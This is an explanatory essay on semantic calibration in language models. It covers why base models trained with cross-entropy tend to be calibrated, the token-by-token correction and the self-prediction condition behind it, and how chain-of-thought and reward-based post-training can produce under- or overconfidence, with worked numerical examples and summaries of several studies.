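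Their conclusion about calibration is weaker, as they acknowledge, because it concerns a single threshold, which is one divided by the number of plausible errors. For a person's birthday, with 364 wrong dates, the threshold is about 0.0027. A model could be overconfident in answers it gives a probability of 0.9 and underconfident in those it gives 0.3, and the two errors could cancel in δ because both probabilities are above the threshold. The set A also groups responses by the probability of the exact string, so "Paris" might be above the threshold and a long sentence naming Paris below it.

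An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), comes closer to calibration about meaning because it defines calibration over pieces of information instead of tokens. If a calibrated model generates each of several facts with a probability of about z, then on average each fact should make up a fraction z of natural text. Kalai and Vempala also note that recalibrating a predictor can improve its cross-entropy. But they study text generated without a prompt, and they assume calibration to derive a rate of error, so the paper is not evidence that base models are calibrated in this sense.

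These theories also don't independently confirm each other. Kalai co-wrote the multicalibration paper with Nakkiran and Błasiok, so both lines of work draw on the same ideas.

Kalai and colleagues add that if pretraining produces calibration, it also produces errors. A model with no information about someone's birthday minimises its expected loss by giving each date a probability of about 1/365. It will then be calibrated, with a confidence of about 0.3% in whichever date it gives, but its answer will almost always be wrong. They estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

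### Why are some image classifiers overconfident?

Image classifiers suggest that training with a proper loss is not enough to ensure calibration. Developers usually train them with cross-entropy too, and the networks are deep enough to represent simple corrections, yet their calibration varies widely. Nakkiran and colleagues cite Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, for severely overconfident classifiers, and Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, for well-calibrated ones.

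Nakkiran and colleagues reply that the difference comes from when training stops. Language model developers stop before the loss on held-out text starts to rise. But image classifier developers care mostly about how many images the network gets wrong, and they often keep training after the loss on new images has begun to rise.

Suppose a classifier has seen the same training images many times and now gets 99% of them right, with a confidence of 0.99. Its confidence on those images is correct, and lowering it would raise the training loss, so the classifier is locally loss-optimal on them. On new images it is just as confident but right only 90% of the time, which is far from locally loss-optimal. Lowering its confidence to 0.9 would reduce the loss by about 0.14 nats per new image, six times the reduction in the 70/60 example, but training never uses the new images and so can't make this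 correction.

So overconfident classifiers don't contradict the theorem, which predicts that their loss on new images could be lower. But they show that the assumption about training holds only if improvements that are easy to find on the training data are also improvements on new data. Błasiok and colleagues made this point before Nakkiran and colleagues applied it to language models. They attribute the poor calibration of earlier classifiers to small datasets that the networks had learned to fit completely. They attribute the better calibration of recent ones to datasets so large that the training loss and the loss on new data are almost the same.

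The reply is plausible, but it explains results that were already known, and Nakkiran and colleagues don't vary when training stops. Researchers could test the explanation directly by training a small base model on repeated passes through a limited body of text, continuing after the loss on held-out text begins to rise, and measuring semantic calibration along the way. If the explanation is right, the model should become overconfident about the meaning of its answers as the held-out loss rises, even though the training objective never changes.

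## Why must the model know its answer distribution in advance?

The correction in the 70/60 example multiplies the probability of every complete response that names Paris by 0.643. A base model can't do this directly, because it computes probabilities only for the next token. To make the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" less likely, it has to change the probabilities of the tokens one by one, starting with the first, before it has named a city. The first token's probabilities must therefore reflect which city the response is likely to name.

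### Correcting one token at a time

Nakkiran and colleagues work out exactly what information the model needs. Let k* be the top class for the question, which here is Paris. The prefix confidence g is the probability that a response will end in that class, given the question and the tokens written so far:

g = Pr[ B_x(z) = k* | x and the first i tokens of z ]

Before the first token, g is the semantic confidence, 0.7. Once the response is complete, g is 1 or 0. In between, it can rise or fall with every token. The class k* stays the same throughout, so even after the model has written "Rome", g is still the probability that the response will give Paris as its answer.

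Now take one token that the model might write next. Of the responses that continue from it, a share g will end in the top class, and the correction multiplies their probability by e^τ. It leaves the other responses, a share of 1 − g, as they were. The average multiplier for responses that begin this way is g·e^τ + (1 − g), which equals

1 + (e^τ − 1)g

The explicit form of Theorem 10 in their paper applies the correction token by token using this factor. The correction multiplies the probability of each possible next token by the factor, with g measured after that token, then divides by the new total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

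The following numbers are invented for illustration and don't come from the paper. Suppose a response to the question about France can begin in three ways. If it begins with "Paris", it always gives Paris as the answer, so g is 1. If it begins with "The", the sentence could still name any of the cities, and g is 0.7. If it begins with "Rome", g is 0.1, because a few of these responses continue along the lines of "Rome is in Italy, so the answer is Paris". With e^τ = 0.643, the correction works out as follows:

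| First token | Probability | g | Factor | Probability × factor | After renormalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.500 | 1.0 | 0.643 | 0.321 | 0.429 |
| "The" | 0.250 | 0.7 | 0.750 | 0.188 | 0.250 |
| "Rome" | 0.250 | 0.1 | 0.964 | 0.241 | 0.321 |

"Paris" loses probability and "Rome" gains some. The probability of "The" doesn't change, because the response has a 0.7 chance of ending in Paris both before and after the model writes that word. Responses that start with "The" are corrected later in the sentence. After "The capital of France is", the model might give Paris a probability of 0.7, Rome 0.2 and Berlin 0.1. The same rule, with g equal to 1, 0 and 0, changes these to 0.6, 0.267 and 0.133.

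Across the three openings, Paris has a total probability of 0.6, as intended. If the model had corrected only the tokens after the first, the total would have fallen no further than 0.667, because half of all responses would still have begun with "Paris" and later tokens could not have changed that answer.

The separate steps reproduce the original correction exactly. At each token, the total the model divides by equals the previous token's factor, so these cancel over a whole response. Only the first total, 0.75, and the last factor remain. The last factor is 0.643 for a response that ends in Paris and 1 for any other, so the steps multiply the probability of every Paris response by 0.643/0.75 = 0.857 and that of every other response by 1/0.75 = 1.333.

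### What the model has to know

The rule is simple, but to apply it the model must already have a value of g for every token it might write next. It also needs to know its semantic confidence at the start, because the size and direction of the correction depend on it. Questions at a confidence of 0.3, for example, may need no correction, or one in the opposite direction.

Theorem 10 shows that if a network already computes these quantities, a small circuit of additions and multiplications can turn its next-token probabilities into the corrected ones. The correction is therefore only as hard to make as g is to compute. The theorem shows that a network can represent the correction, but not that pretraining would find it, and Nakkiran and colleagues say they can't yet fully answer which adjustments are easy to learn.

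The theorem proves only that knowing g is sufficient, but its formula implies that it is nearly necessary too. A network that applied the correction exactly would in effect have computed g, because g can be worked out from the probabilities before and after the correction, given the starting confidence and τ. For example, "The" kept its probability of 0.25, so its factor must have equalled the total, 0.75, which makes g equal to 0.7.

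If a model can't predict its own answers, the theory gives no reason to expect calibration. This doesn't mean calibration will fail, because the model might still be calibrated for some unrelated reason.

For their experiments, Nakkiran and colleagues replace the theorem's condition with a simpler one, which they call Claim 11 and describe as heuristic. They expect a base model to be semantically calibrated on a set of questions if LoRA fine-tuning can easily teach it to give its own answer distribution from the question alone.

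Claim 11 considers only the moment before the first token, whereas the theorem also covers all later prefixes. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that prediction is probably hardest at this point, because the model has written nothing that could narrow down the answer. Claim 11 also requires the model to predict its whole answer distribution, whereas the theorem needs only the top class and its probability, so the claim is stricter than necessary. A model might be able to predict that it will answer 72 about 30% of the time but not how the other 70% will be distributed, and a test based on Claim 11 would count that partly as a failure to predict its answers.

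The condition requires the model to predict the distribution of its own answers, whether or not they are correct. Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in 80% of its responses. The answer is wrong, but the model meets the condition on this question if it can predict this percentage before answering. If the model is overconfident at that level, it can correct this as in the 70/60 example, by lowering its confidence on every question it answers with 80% confidence. To do so, it has to identify these questions and the responses to make less likely, but it doesn't have to identify which of its answers are wrong.

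For the same reason, researchers can check the condition using only the questions and the model's responses. In principle, they could therefore predict whether a model will be calibrated on questions that have no answer key.

When every answer is a single token, as on a multiple-choice question, a model meets the condition almost automatically, because its next-token probabilities are already its answer distribution.

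Sentence answers are a stronger test. Nakkiran and colleagues varied the structure of the example sentences in their prompts so that the models would also vary their wording. One example answer is that Weng earned "only $10". The word "only" fits a small sum better than a large one, so writing it changes the probabilities of the possible answers. To correct its confidence properly, the model has to account for this change before it reaches the number.

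But much of a typical sentence adds no difficulty. In another example, "She would need to read 42 pages", the first five words fit almost any number. Like "The" in the table, they need no correction, so the model can wait until it reaches the number to make one. How much harder a sentence is than a bare answer therefore depends on how closely its early words are tied to the answer, which can't be judged from the sentence's length alone.

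### The LoRA probe

Nakkiran and colleagues tested Claim 11 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They used five Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and three response styles: a bare answer, a sentence, and written reasoning followed by an answer. For each of the 15 combinations of model and style, they trained a probe to predict the model's own answers.

Each probe was the base model with a rank-8 LoRA add-on. LoRA freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, rank 8 means training 16,000 new numbers instead of adjusting a million. Such an add-on can use what the model already computes but has limited capacity to learn a new skill.

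The researchers sampled 50 responses to each question from the model and kept only the answer from each. They then trained the probe to give those answers immediately after the question. If 35 of the 50 responses gave the answer 72, then 72 was the target in 35 of that question's 50 training examples, so the probe's loss on the question was lowest when it gave 72 a probability of 0.7. The correct answer was a target only if the model had produced it. The researchers held out 2,000 questions to test the probes.

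They scored each probe by its KL gap, where KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL gap = average of −ln(probability the probe gives to a sampled answer) − semantic entropy

The first term is the probe's loss when it predicts answers sampled from the original model. The second is the lowest loss any predictor could reach, which is usually above zero because even a perfect estimate of the distribution doesn't determine which answer will be sampled. If we didn't subtract it, a model whose answers vary widely would look hard to predict even if the probe had learned its distribution perfectly.

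Suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so its semantic entropy is 0.80. A probe that predicts 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.83, so the gap between its loss and the entropy is about 0.03. A probe that gives the top answer only 0.1 and divides the rest equally between the other two has a loss of 1.85 and a gap of 1.05.

Nakkiran and colleagues plotted each probe's KL gap against the original model's calibration error (smECE). Combinations with a small gap also had a small error. The combinations with a large gap and a large error were those that used chain-of-thought, and the 0.5-billion-parameter model answering in sentences.

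The small model's result is the most interesting of the 15. It is an exception to the findings that base models are generally calibrated when they answer directly and that size makes little difference. But it fits Claim 11, because the probe also predicted this model's answers poorly. The simpler theory that base models are calibrated unless they reason first would have been wrong about this case.

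It is unclear why this combination fails. A very small model may not settle on an answer to a word problem until it reaches the number, and by then its earlier words may have influenced the result. The method of extracting answers could also have contributed. The extracting model was instructed to return any response without a number unchanged, so each such response could count as a separate answer. Such answers would be hard for a probe to predict and would distort the measured confidence.

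The other 14 points provide less evidence than their number suggests. In the bare-answer style, the model's response is already what the probe has to produce, so the probe has little to learn and a small gap is almost guaranteed. The five points with written reasoning differ from the rest in many ways besides predictability, including response length and accuracy, so anything that made written reasoning harm calibration would produce much the same plot. Only the contrast between the smallest model and the four larger ones, when all five answer in sentences, links predictability to calibration within a single style of direct answering, and that contrast depends on one point.

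The points also aren't independent, because they come from five models in one family answering questions from one dataset. The result makes Claim 11 more believable for Qwen2.5 on school mathematics, but it can't show how strong the relation is in general or whether it holds for trivia. A sharper test would keep the model and its responses fixed and change only the rule that groups them, with some groupings easy to predict and others hard.

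The probe also does not directly test the theory, which concerns adjustments that the model could easily have learned during pretraining. The researchers trained the probe after pretraining, on thousands of questions paired with the model's own answers, which is data that pretraining does not provide. A successful probe shows that the finished network contains usable information about its answers, but not whether pretraining ever used that information to correct the model's confidence. The probe could also fail only because its add-on was too small or because the researchers trained it for just one pass through the data.

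### Can models predict their own answers?

Other experiments support the more basic idea that a network holds information about its answer before it begins to write. In the closest early example, from the same 2022 paper as the multiple-choice results, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. Nakkiran and colleagues based their training procedure partly on this experiment.

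Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question at temperature 1. If 20 were correct, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They added an output to the model that gives a single probability at the last token of the question, and fine-tuned the whole network with it. The largest model's predictions were very well calibrated on trivia questions it had not seen in training.

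The predictions carried over only partly to other tasks. The table gives the AUROC for separating questions that the 52-billion-parameter model answered correctly more than half the time from those it didn't. In the right-hand column, the training data included every task except GSM8K.

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
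| Story completion (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Calibration transferred less well than these figures suggest. After training on trivia alone, the predictions were often badly calibrated on other tasks and were mostly too low. This counts against the idea that a pretrained network has one confidence signal that can be read off for any question. But Claim 11 only requires that the information be easy to extract for each kind of question separately.

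P(IK) also differs from semantic confidence. If the model's top answer is correct and makes up 20 of 30 samples, both are 0.67. But if the model gives the same wrong answer 30 times, its semantic confidence is 1 and the target for P(IK) is 0. Predicting P(IK) therefore takes some knowledge of the truth, which Claim 11 doesn't require. A model could predict P(IK) fairly well just by recognising that a question is hard for everyone.

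Kadavath and colleagues raise this last concern themselves, and to address it they compared two models of roughly equal ability that had different pretraining data. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own P(IK) than the other's, and training on what the model itself knew helped a little. So the predictions depend partly on the particular model, but probably also depend a good deal on how difficult the question is in general.

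A more recent experiment comes closer to predicting the answer distribution itself. In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and trained a separate small network on its hidden state, the list of numbers the model has computed by the end of the question. The small network uses these numbers to predict where the meanings of the model's answers will fall in a space that places similar meanings close together. They trained it on 4,000 questions with 32 sampled answers each, for seven models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, most of them instruction-tuned.

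The predicted spread of the answers helped identify questions that the model would get wrong. Its average AUROC was 0.708 on TriviaQA, against 0.699 for the spread of the actual samples, and 0.623 against 0.647 on open-ended questions from MMLU. A network with at most about 10 million parameters could therefore replace 32 sampled answers for this purpose with almost no loss. Semantic entropy computed from samples reached 0.804 on TriviaQA, which was better than both the network's prediction and the sampled spread it was trained to imitate.

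This shows that information about the spread of the answers is available before the first answer token and is fairly easy to extract. It doesn't show that the predicted distributions were accurate, because a network that had learned to recognise hard questions, without predicting the model's answers, could score just as well.

*Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) trained linear classifiers, among the simplest kinds of probe, to predict a model's eventual answer on eight multiple-choice datasets from its internal state at the end of the prompt. The classifiers beat chance on all eight, even though the models wrote an explanation before choosing. This is evidence that the models have some advance information about their answers, but it doesn't show that the information would be enough for calibration, because beating chance is a much lower standard than matching an answer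 distribution.

Language models are much worse at describing their own behaviour when asked directly. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models predicted properties of their own responses about as well as a rule that always guesses the most common answer. Fine-tuning on 30,000 examples improved their predictions, but some properties remained hard, and GPT-4o still struggled to predict the third word of its response. Claim 11 allows for such differences because it makes calibration depend on which feature of a response the grouping rule picks out. A model might predict which city it will name but predict the third word of its response poorly.

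*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports similarly weak self-prediction. When models saw the exact test questions and predicted how often they would behave in a certain way, the average correlation between their predictions and their behaviour was only 0.24. When they instead saw a record of their past behaviour, the correlation was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for another model given the same record. The models therefore showed no sign of special access to facts about themselves.

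This isn't evidence against Claim 11, which requires only that a network have information it can use when computing the next token. The claim doesn't depend on whether the model can put that information into words, or on whether an outside observer could predict its answers equally well. This does, however, make "know" a risky word for what the theory requires. A model can meet the requirement without being able to report on itself, so semantic calibration wouldn't show that it has this ability.

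## What happens when the model reasons before answering?

When a base model answers a trivia question directly, it may have most of the information about its answer before it writes the first word. When it uses chain-of-thought on a hard mathematics problem, it works out the answer in the steps it writes, so it may not have a good estimate of its answer distribution at the start. If it doesn't, the argument for semantic calibration no longer applies.

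Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predicted that chain-of-thought could break calibration, and the base models they tested on mathematics did become underconfident when they used it. Several other studies report that reasoning makes models overconfident, but most of those studies measure a different kind of confidence.

### Why reasoning can break the mechanism

In one GSM8K problem from the researchers' prompts, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model has to find the total. Suppose 60% of a base model's responses reach the right answer, 72, and this confidence is too low. To correct it, the model has to raise the probability of the tokens that lead to 72. The prefix confidence might be 0.9 after "48/2 = 24" and 0.02 after "48/2 = 26", so the correction makes "24" more likely and "26" less likely.

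Here the model has to look only one step ahead. In a longer problem, it may have to choose between two equations early on, several lines before it is clear which one leads to its usual answer. If the model needs to write out those lines to do the calculation, it can't use their result when it chooses the equation. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that chain-of-thought is powerful for the same reason, since it lets the model do more computation than it could if it answered immediately.

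The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a model that doesn't meet it may be miscalibrated but doesn't have to be. The theory also doesn't predict whether the model would be overconfident or underconfident. Some reasoning still leaves the answer predictable in advance. A model that could name the capital of France immediately can probably still predict its answer if it first writes two sentences about French history.

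### Underconfidence in base models

In the chain-of-thought tests, each prompt contained five solved problems with the reasoning written out. The base models were underconfident on both GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2, a set of mostly competition-level problems. Base models were well calibrated on the same datasets when they answered in a word or a sentence, so mathematics alone can't be the cause of the underconfidence. For the Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, the smECE on OpenMathInstruct-2 appears to be 0.20 to 0.23 with reasoning and 0.02 to 0.03 without it.

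Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the underconfidence to how they score answers. Semantic accuracy depends only on the most common answer, which on GSM8K was almost always correct even when many individual responses were wrong.

Suppose 30 of 50 responses to a problem give 72 and the other 20 are scattered over several other numbers. The semantic confidence is 0.6. If the leading answer gets 60% of the samples on each of 100 problems and is right on 95 of them, the model is underconfident by 35 percentage points on these problems. The leading answer is right so often because correct solutions all arrive at the same number, which easily outnumbers any single wrong answer when mistakes are scattered. On the other five problems, a tempting misreading might lead most responses to the same wrong answer.

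A confidence of 0.6 is still informative about a single response. On 95 of the 100 problems, 60% of the responses are correct, so a response drawn at random from all 100 problems is correct between 57% and 59% of the time. Someone who uses a single sampled solution should be about 60% confident in it, while someone who takes the majority answer should be 95% confident.

By the theory, this underconfidence means that the model could have had a lower loss. Raising the confidence from 0.6 to 0.95 on these problems would save

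0.95 × ln(0.95/0.6) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.4) = 0.33 nats per problem

This is about 15 times the reduction in loss in the 70/60 example. The adjustments in the theorem can multiply the probability of the top class by at most e before renormalising. That would raise the confidence only to 0.80, but it would still reduce the loss by 0.24 nats. The error therefore more plausibly survived pretraining because the correction was hard to learn than because it would have reduced the loss too little. To make the correction, the model would have to identify which steps lead to its most common answer. Since that answer is nearly always right, this would come close to solving the problem in advance.

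Another possible explanation, which doesn't depend on foresight, is that small errors in token probabilities compound over a long solution. Suppose a solution has 100 tokens at which a slip would change the answer, and the model gives the right token a probability of 0.995 each time. It makes no slips in 61% of its responses. If the calibrated probability were 0.9995, the figure would be 95%. A difference of less than half a percentage point per token would barely show in a test of next-token calibration, but it produces a 34-point gap over the whole solution. Sampling at a slightly lower temperature would remove much of this kind of underconfidence. That looks like an easy correction to learn, so it would be odd for pretraining to have missed it, but the researchers sampled only at temperature 1 and so can't rule out this explanation.

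Unfinished responses might also contribute. Mistral-7B has no chain-of-thought result on OpenMathInstruct-2 because it did not finish its responses within the maximum length. If other models sometimes failed to reach a final answer, and the extraction program counted whatever it extracted as a separate answer, their measured confidence would be too low.

Post-trained models that reasoned first were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. Problem difficulty may explain part of the difference. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so a model that gets 98% of problems right can be overconfident by at most two percentage points on average, and any larger error has to be underconfidence. This limit matters much less on harder problems, so it doesn't explain why the base models were underconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 as well.

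Nakkiran and colleagues tested chain-of-thought prompts only on mathematics, not on TriviaQA or on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be hard for OpenAI's models. The two mathematics datasets also overlap, since about 16% of the problems in OpenMathInstruct-2 derive from GSM8K. The results therefore show that reasoning can harm semantic calibration on mathematics, but they don't show what it does when the model only has to recall a fact.

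### Why do other studies find overconfidence?

Zhang and colleagues (2024) had already reported that chain-of-thought prompts could lead to miscalibration. They also found that calibration first got worse and then improved as they added examples to the prompt. Nakkiran and colleagues cite this work as agreeing with theirs, but warn that such studies don't all define confidence the same way.

The choice of confidence measure can change whether the model appears overconfident or underconfident. In the example of the 100 mathematics problems, suppose every response states its conclusion in the last line of its reasoning and then repeats it as the final answer. The probability of the final answer's tokens might be 0.99 in every response, because the model only has to copy a number it has just written. Fewer than 60% of the individual responses are correct, so the model is overconfident by about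 40 points by this measure, but underconfident by 35 points by semantic confidence on the same samples.

In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) compared several measures on four post-trained vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They tested each model with and without reasoning on four datasets, for 16 comparisons. Three of the measures can be scored for calibration: the probability of the answer tokens, a form of P(True) that uses the probability of "yes", and the share of 10 sampled answers that agree with the majority, which is close to semantic confidence. The table shows the expected calibration error of each, averaged over the 16 comparisons.

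| Measure of confidence | Average error without reasoning | Average error with reasoning | Comparisons in which reasoning reduced the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of answer tokens | 0.25 | 0.32 | 3 of 16 |
| Probability of "yes" | 0.34 | 0.33 | 10 of 16 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.34 | 0.24 | 16 of 16 |

In 13 comparisons, reasoning worsened the calibration of answer-token probabilities but improved the calibration of agreement. This is the best evidence that reports of overconfidence after reasoning depend on the measure, because each comparison uses the same models and questions for both measures.

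Welch and colleagues call their explanation for the first row "implicit answer conditioning". As the reasoning converges on a conclusion, the final answer becomes easier to predict from the preceding text, whether or not the conclusion is right. The token probability then measures how well the answer fits the reasoning. In one of their examples, a model answers 3 inches when the correct length is 2, and its confidence in the wrong answer rises sharply as it reasons.

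The researchers tested the explanation on 3,900 responses where the reasoning mentioned the final answer. They replaced each mention with a mask and recomputed the answer's probability. They then scored how well these probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is no better than random and 1 is perfect. The score rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 that the model reached without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. The final answers stayed the same, so the improvement can't come from better accuracy. The results were less clear on mathematical questions, where masking random tokens did considerable damage, probably because it removed steps that the solution needed.

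Confidence was lower on all the measures when the reasoning was longer, presumably because models write more about harder questions. The length of the reasoning therefore doesn't explain the inflated probabilities.

### Why did agreement improve in one study and get worse in the other?

The improvement in agreement appears to conflict with the results for base models, whose semantic calibration got worse when they reasoned. The figures for one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, suggest how to reconcile the two. The last two columns are estimates of average agreement, calculated by adding the calibration error to the accuracy, which is correct if the model was overconfident at every confidence level.

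| Dataset | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Estimated agreement without reasoning | Estimated agreement with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 79.2% | 76.8% | 94% | 87% |
| General knowledge (OK-VQA) | 56.0% | 54.1% | 79% | 76% |
| Expert-level questions (MMMU-Pro) | 38.5% | 48.0% | 91% | 82% |
| Visual mathematics (MathVista) | 64.1% | 73.6% | 88% | 87% |

Without reasoning, the model's answers agreed with each other far more often than they were correct. Reasoning seems to have lowered the agreement on all four datasets, and it raised accuracy on the two that needed several steps. Both changes reduce overconfidence. Similar changes in a base model that is already calibrated would make it underconfident, as Nakkiran and colleagues found. Reasoning could therefore have lowered confidence relative to accuracy in both studies, improving calibration in one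 and harming it in the other only because the first model started out overconfident and the second started out calibrated.

This is an inference from two different experiments. All the vision-language models were post-trained, and the researchers used different sampling settings for different models. Calibration errors also remained large after reasoning, from 0.10 to 0.54 across the 16 comparisons. Reasoning didn't always make agreement better at separating right answers from wrong ones. For Qwen3-VL-8B on pet breeds, the rank correlation between agreement and correctness fell from 0.284 to 0.146.

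### Stated confidence and longer reasoning

Other studies found overconfidence by asking models to state their confidence as a percentage. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025, all trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems in steps. The models often stated more than 85% confidence even when they were wrong.

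The researchers also varied how long two of the models, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could reason. On GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, more reasoning raised accuracy by 10.8% and reduced calibration error by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, which has questions of fact, accuracy barely improved and calibration error grew. This makes sense, since a model that never learned a date can't work it out by reasoning longer, though it can produce more text in support of a guess.

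Mei and colleagues then selected the questions that a model got wrong at every level of reasoning. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so the calibration error equals the average stated confidence. This average rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude between the lowest and highest levels of reasoning. Longer reasoning therefore made these models more confident in some wrong answers, even though it improved their calibration on average over all the questions.

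Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) report in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* that larger reasoning budgets consistently impaired calibration, which they measured by how well models judged scientists' confidence. The models read statements from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports and guessed whether the reports' scientists had attached low, medium, high or very high confidence to each. A model that overestimates the scientists' confidence is not necessarily overconfident in its own answers, so this result has little bearing on semantic calibration.

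Even for stated confidence, the evidence is mixed. Welch and colleagues cite Yoon and colleagues (2025), who found that slow, deliberate reasoning improved the calibration of the confidence that text-only models reported. None of these studies of stated confidence tests whether a base model's sampled answers are calibrated.

### Can a model predict success without predicting the answer?

Before it starts reasoning, a model might be able to predict that it will probably solve a problem without being able to predict the answer. Similarly, a person can be 95% sure of getting 4,827 × 396 right on paper without knowing the product in advance.

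Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, train models to state their confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model estimates its chance of solving the problem. After reasoning, it estimates the chance that the answer it gave is right. The two estimates need different training targets. If 6 of 10 attempts at a problem succeed, the target for the first estimate is 0.6 in all 10 attempts. The target for the second is 1 in the six successful attempts and 0 in the other four. The closer each estimate is to its target, the more reward the model receives.

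On a set of mathematics problems, this method gave the second estimate of a 7-billion-parameter model a calibration error of 0.028, compared with 0.059 for the best method that asked for only one estimate. The researchers also trained models with the two targets swapped. On the mathematics problems, the swap slightly lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's error, to 0.024, but raised a 30-billion-parameter model's error from 0.022 to 0.087. On three other datasets, both models had lower errors with the matched targets. This supports the distinction, although the comparison covers only two models.

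The second estimate was usually close to the first. On the three other datasets, the 7-billion-parameter model raised its confidence by an average of 5 percentage points after a correct answer and lowered it by 3.6 after a wrong one. Either much of the information the model could use to estimate its chance of being correct was available before it began reasoning, or it made little use of the information that reasoning added.

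Semantic calibration requires more than knowing the chance of success. From that chance, the model might learn that its confidence needs to rise from 0.6 to 0.95, but it also has to know which tokens to make more likely, which depends on the answer each token leads to. The estimate before reasoning in *CALIBER* therefore doesn't test the condition that Nakkiran and colleagues propose.

A direct test would check whether a probe can predict the final answer before the reasoning begins. The linear classifiers in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* come close, but they only chose among a few listed options, which is much easier than predicting an unknown number. The LoRA probes on GSM8K had to predict the number, and they did poorly when the model used chain-of-thought.

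Welch and colleagues stopped Qwen3-VL-8B at successive points in its reasoning on visual mathematics questions and measured how likely it was to give its eventual answer if it had to answer immediately. The probability rose as the reasoning went on, at nearly the same rate for right and wrong answers. This fits the idea that the model was still working out its answer as it wrote. But a network can contain information about where its reasoning will lead that doesn't show up when it has to answer early, so a trained probe might have predicted the answer sooner.

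### Is it better to answer directly?

Models may lose little by answering factual questions directly. Reasoning slightly lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on general knowledge and pet breeds, and it required much more computation. On visual mathematics, the model wrote an average of 168 tokens of reasoning before an answer of one or two tokens, so sampling enough responses to measure agreement took about a hundred times as many tokens as with direct answers.

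The accuracy lost by answering directly is harder to accept on problems that need several steps. If a base model's direct answers are right only 20% of the time, and the majority answer after reasoning is right 95% of the time, nearly everyone would prefer the majority answer, even if the model's confidence in it is 35 points too low.

The confidence measured from direct answers is the chance that the direct answer is right, so it can't usefully be paired with an answer that the model reached by reasoning.

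A developer could instead correct the confidence afterwards. With a few hundred solved problems, the developer can easily learn that answers with a confidence of 0.6 are correct 95% of the time, and report 95% instead. But this requires an answer key, and semantic calibration is appealing partly because it requires none. The correction may also fail on other problems. When they reasoned, the post-trained models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2, so a correction fitted to GSM8K would have raised their confidence on OpenMathInstruct-2, where it was already too high.

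## Does calibration depend on the training loss?

Unlike chain-of-thought, post-training changes the model itself, so comparing direct answers before and after it tests another part of the explanation, the role of the training loss. The equivalence between calibration and local loss optimality requires a proper loss. Pretraining uses one, cross-entropy, and so does supervised fine-tuning, which trains a base model further on example answers. Training on preferences or rewards doesn't minimise a proper loss on text. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore see no reason to expect calibration after it, though their theory doesn't rule it out.

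They found that many post-trained models were miscalibrated when they answered directly, and that most of these were overconfident. But developers often combine several kinds of training in one model, so we can't tell from this overall result which kind caused the miscalibration.

Some of the errors are also suspiciously large. On OpenMathInstruct-2, each of the six post-trained Qwen3 models appears to have an smECE of at least 0.88 in one response style. An error of 0.95 means a model gives the same answer in almost every sample and is almost never right. The researchers noticed that Qwen models sometimes wrote out their reasoning when asked for a single word, and excluded responses with more than 15 characters before the first line break. A response that began with a short line before its reasoning would pass this filter, and the extraction program might count that line as the answer every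 time. This is only a guess, but it is a reason to give more weight to comparisons between versions of one model.

### Why rewards concentrate probability

Suppose a model's top answer is right on 60% of a group of questions, its second-ranked answer is right on the other 40%, and the model can't distinguish the two kinds of question. As in the 70/60 example, cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives its top answer a probability of 0.6.

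Now suppose that training instead gives the model one point for each right answer. If it gives its favourite a probability of q, its average reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

The reward keeps rising until q = 1, when the model always gives its most likely answer. Its confidence therefore rises to 100%, while its accuracy stays at 60%.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has a similar effect by a different route. It trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a judge has preferred one response, w, to the other, l. The loss for each pair is

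−ln σ( β [ ln(p(w)/p₀(w)) − ln(p(l)/p₀(l)) ] )

Here p is the model's current probability for a response, p₀ is its probability before DPO, and σ converts log-odds into a probability. The setting β controls how strongly the loss keeps the model close to its starting point. The DPO loss is also a cross-entropy loss, but it scores predictions of which response the judge will prefer, so it doesn't reward accurate probabilities for the responses themselves.

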